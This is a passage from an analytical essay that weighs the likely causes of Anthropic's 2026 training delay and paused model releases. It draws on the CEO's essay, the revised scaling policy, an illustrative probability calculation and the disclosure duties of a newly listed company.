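The essay also had a political purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles, including limits on the pace of frontier AI, and called Anthropic's own steps "a demonstration of our belief" in them. A company that wants a law requiring pauses has reason to show that it can withstand a pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that pressure for new restrictions was growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. That could explain the essay's timing, but it is less likely to explain the delay, which had already begun, unless the company planned both together.

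Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7 percent on the morning of the essay. Nolan also reported that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and that a coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company therefore had reason to reassure the public. Nobody could be sure beforehand how investors would react, so the rise doesn't show that Anthropic delayed training to please them. Rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption may also have affected the price.

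### What to look for in January

Amodei said the company could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Readers will be able to check whether it extends the delay, which is unusual for a stated reason. But satisfaction is a matter of judgement, so Anthropic could resume training on time without having improved much.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that safety concerns caused the delay and a 40 percent chance that it was a normal gap between training runs. The reader might put the chance of an extension at 30 percent if safety concerns caused the delay and 5 percent if it was a normal gap. An extension would then raise the chance that safety concerns were the cause to 90 percent (0.18 / 0.20). A restart in January would lower it only to 52.5 percent (0.42 / 0.80).

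These numbers are illustrative, and late chips could also cause an extension. But if the numbers are roughly right, an on-time restart would be weak evidence against Amodei. The restart would be more informative if Anthropic also published what it had changed in its security and alignment work, and an assessor confirmed that those changes hadn't been in place in November.

### Did Anthropic's safety policy require any of these changes?

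Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The February 2026 revision, version 3.0, loosened that commitment. Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that rival models pose similar risks.

The policy did not cause the June withdrawal. Anthropic was standing by Fable 5's safeguards when the government ordered it to act.

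Mythos Preview was the first model to get a system card under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic corrected the card on April 8 and April 14, according to a separate set of notes titled *Claude Mythos Preview*. The policy's requirements didn't cause the restriction, according to *Overview*. Anthropic could have presented the restriction as proof that its policy worked, as a company mainly concerned with its image might have done. Mythos Preview therefore isn't good evidence that a safety framework stopped a release, though the policy may have influenced which tests the company ran.

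The November training delay doesn't follow from an older rule either. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for the next generation of models than it then met. Anthropic set this standard and announced that it fell short at about the same time, so the standard is weaker evidence of the reason for the delay than a threshold published months earlier would be. For the paused releases, Amodei referred to the standard that "we believe" more capable models require. That standard might be a written threshold or the judgement of the people in charge.

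Since February, Anthropic appears to have held models back by choice, not because its policy required it to. Defenders can say that it acted responsibly without being compelled, while critics can answer that it remains free not to pause. Outsiders cannot tell from either argument what Anthropic will do next time, though a firm commitment would at least help them predict it.

### What a prospectus can add

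When a company sells shares to the public for the first time, it must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Under US securities law, buyers can sue the company if the prospectus contains a false statement of an important fact or a misleading omission, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable, unless they can show they took reasonable care. A specific account of a delay in a prospectus therefore deserves more trust than the same account in a blog post.

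A general warning that the company may delay models for safety reasons is much less useful, since almost any AI developer could truthfully write one. The prospectus would help explain a particular delay only if it identified the model, the earlier plan and the reason for changing it.

The prospectus could also help show when executives decided on the training delay, which began in the same month that Anthropic's shares started trading. If it mentions the delay, they had decided on it before the sale. If it doesn't, they may have decided later, or they may have thought that six weeks wouldn't matter to investors. That second explanation would be awkward for Amodei, who called the delay very substantial, although a delay can matter a great deal to competitors without changing the value of a share.

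Legal liability doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. Listed drug companies also have duties to investors, yet they didn't disclose most of the refuse-to-file letters they received.

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, investors can also sue over false statements in its chief executive's essays. They would have to show that Amodei knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, and the law gives extra protection to forecasts with suitable warnings. His account of why Anthropic had already delayed training therefore carries more legal risk than his remarks about January.

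### How well each cause is established

The June withdrawal has by far the best-established cause. Anthropic and the government agree that the company withdrew access because of the government's order, and access returned as soon as the order ended. They disagree about why the government issued it.

Hacking risk was probably a cause of the restriction of Mythos Preview. It explains who received the model and what Anthropic changed before releasing a similar one to everyone. But outsiders can't say whether Anthropic had the computing capacity for a general release in April.

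The November delays have the weakest evidence. For the training delay, there is a stated length and an earlier statement from a spokesperson, and a review is still to come, but no one outside Anthropic has confirmed the original schedule. There is even less evidence for the paused releases. The system cards for those models could add some by including the original launch dates and the classifiers' scores before and after the pause.
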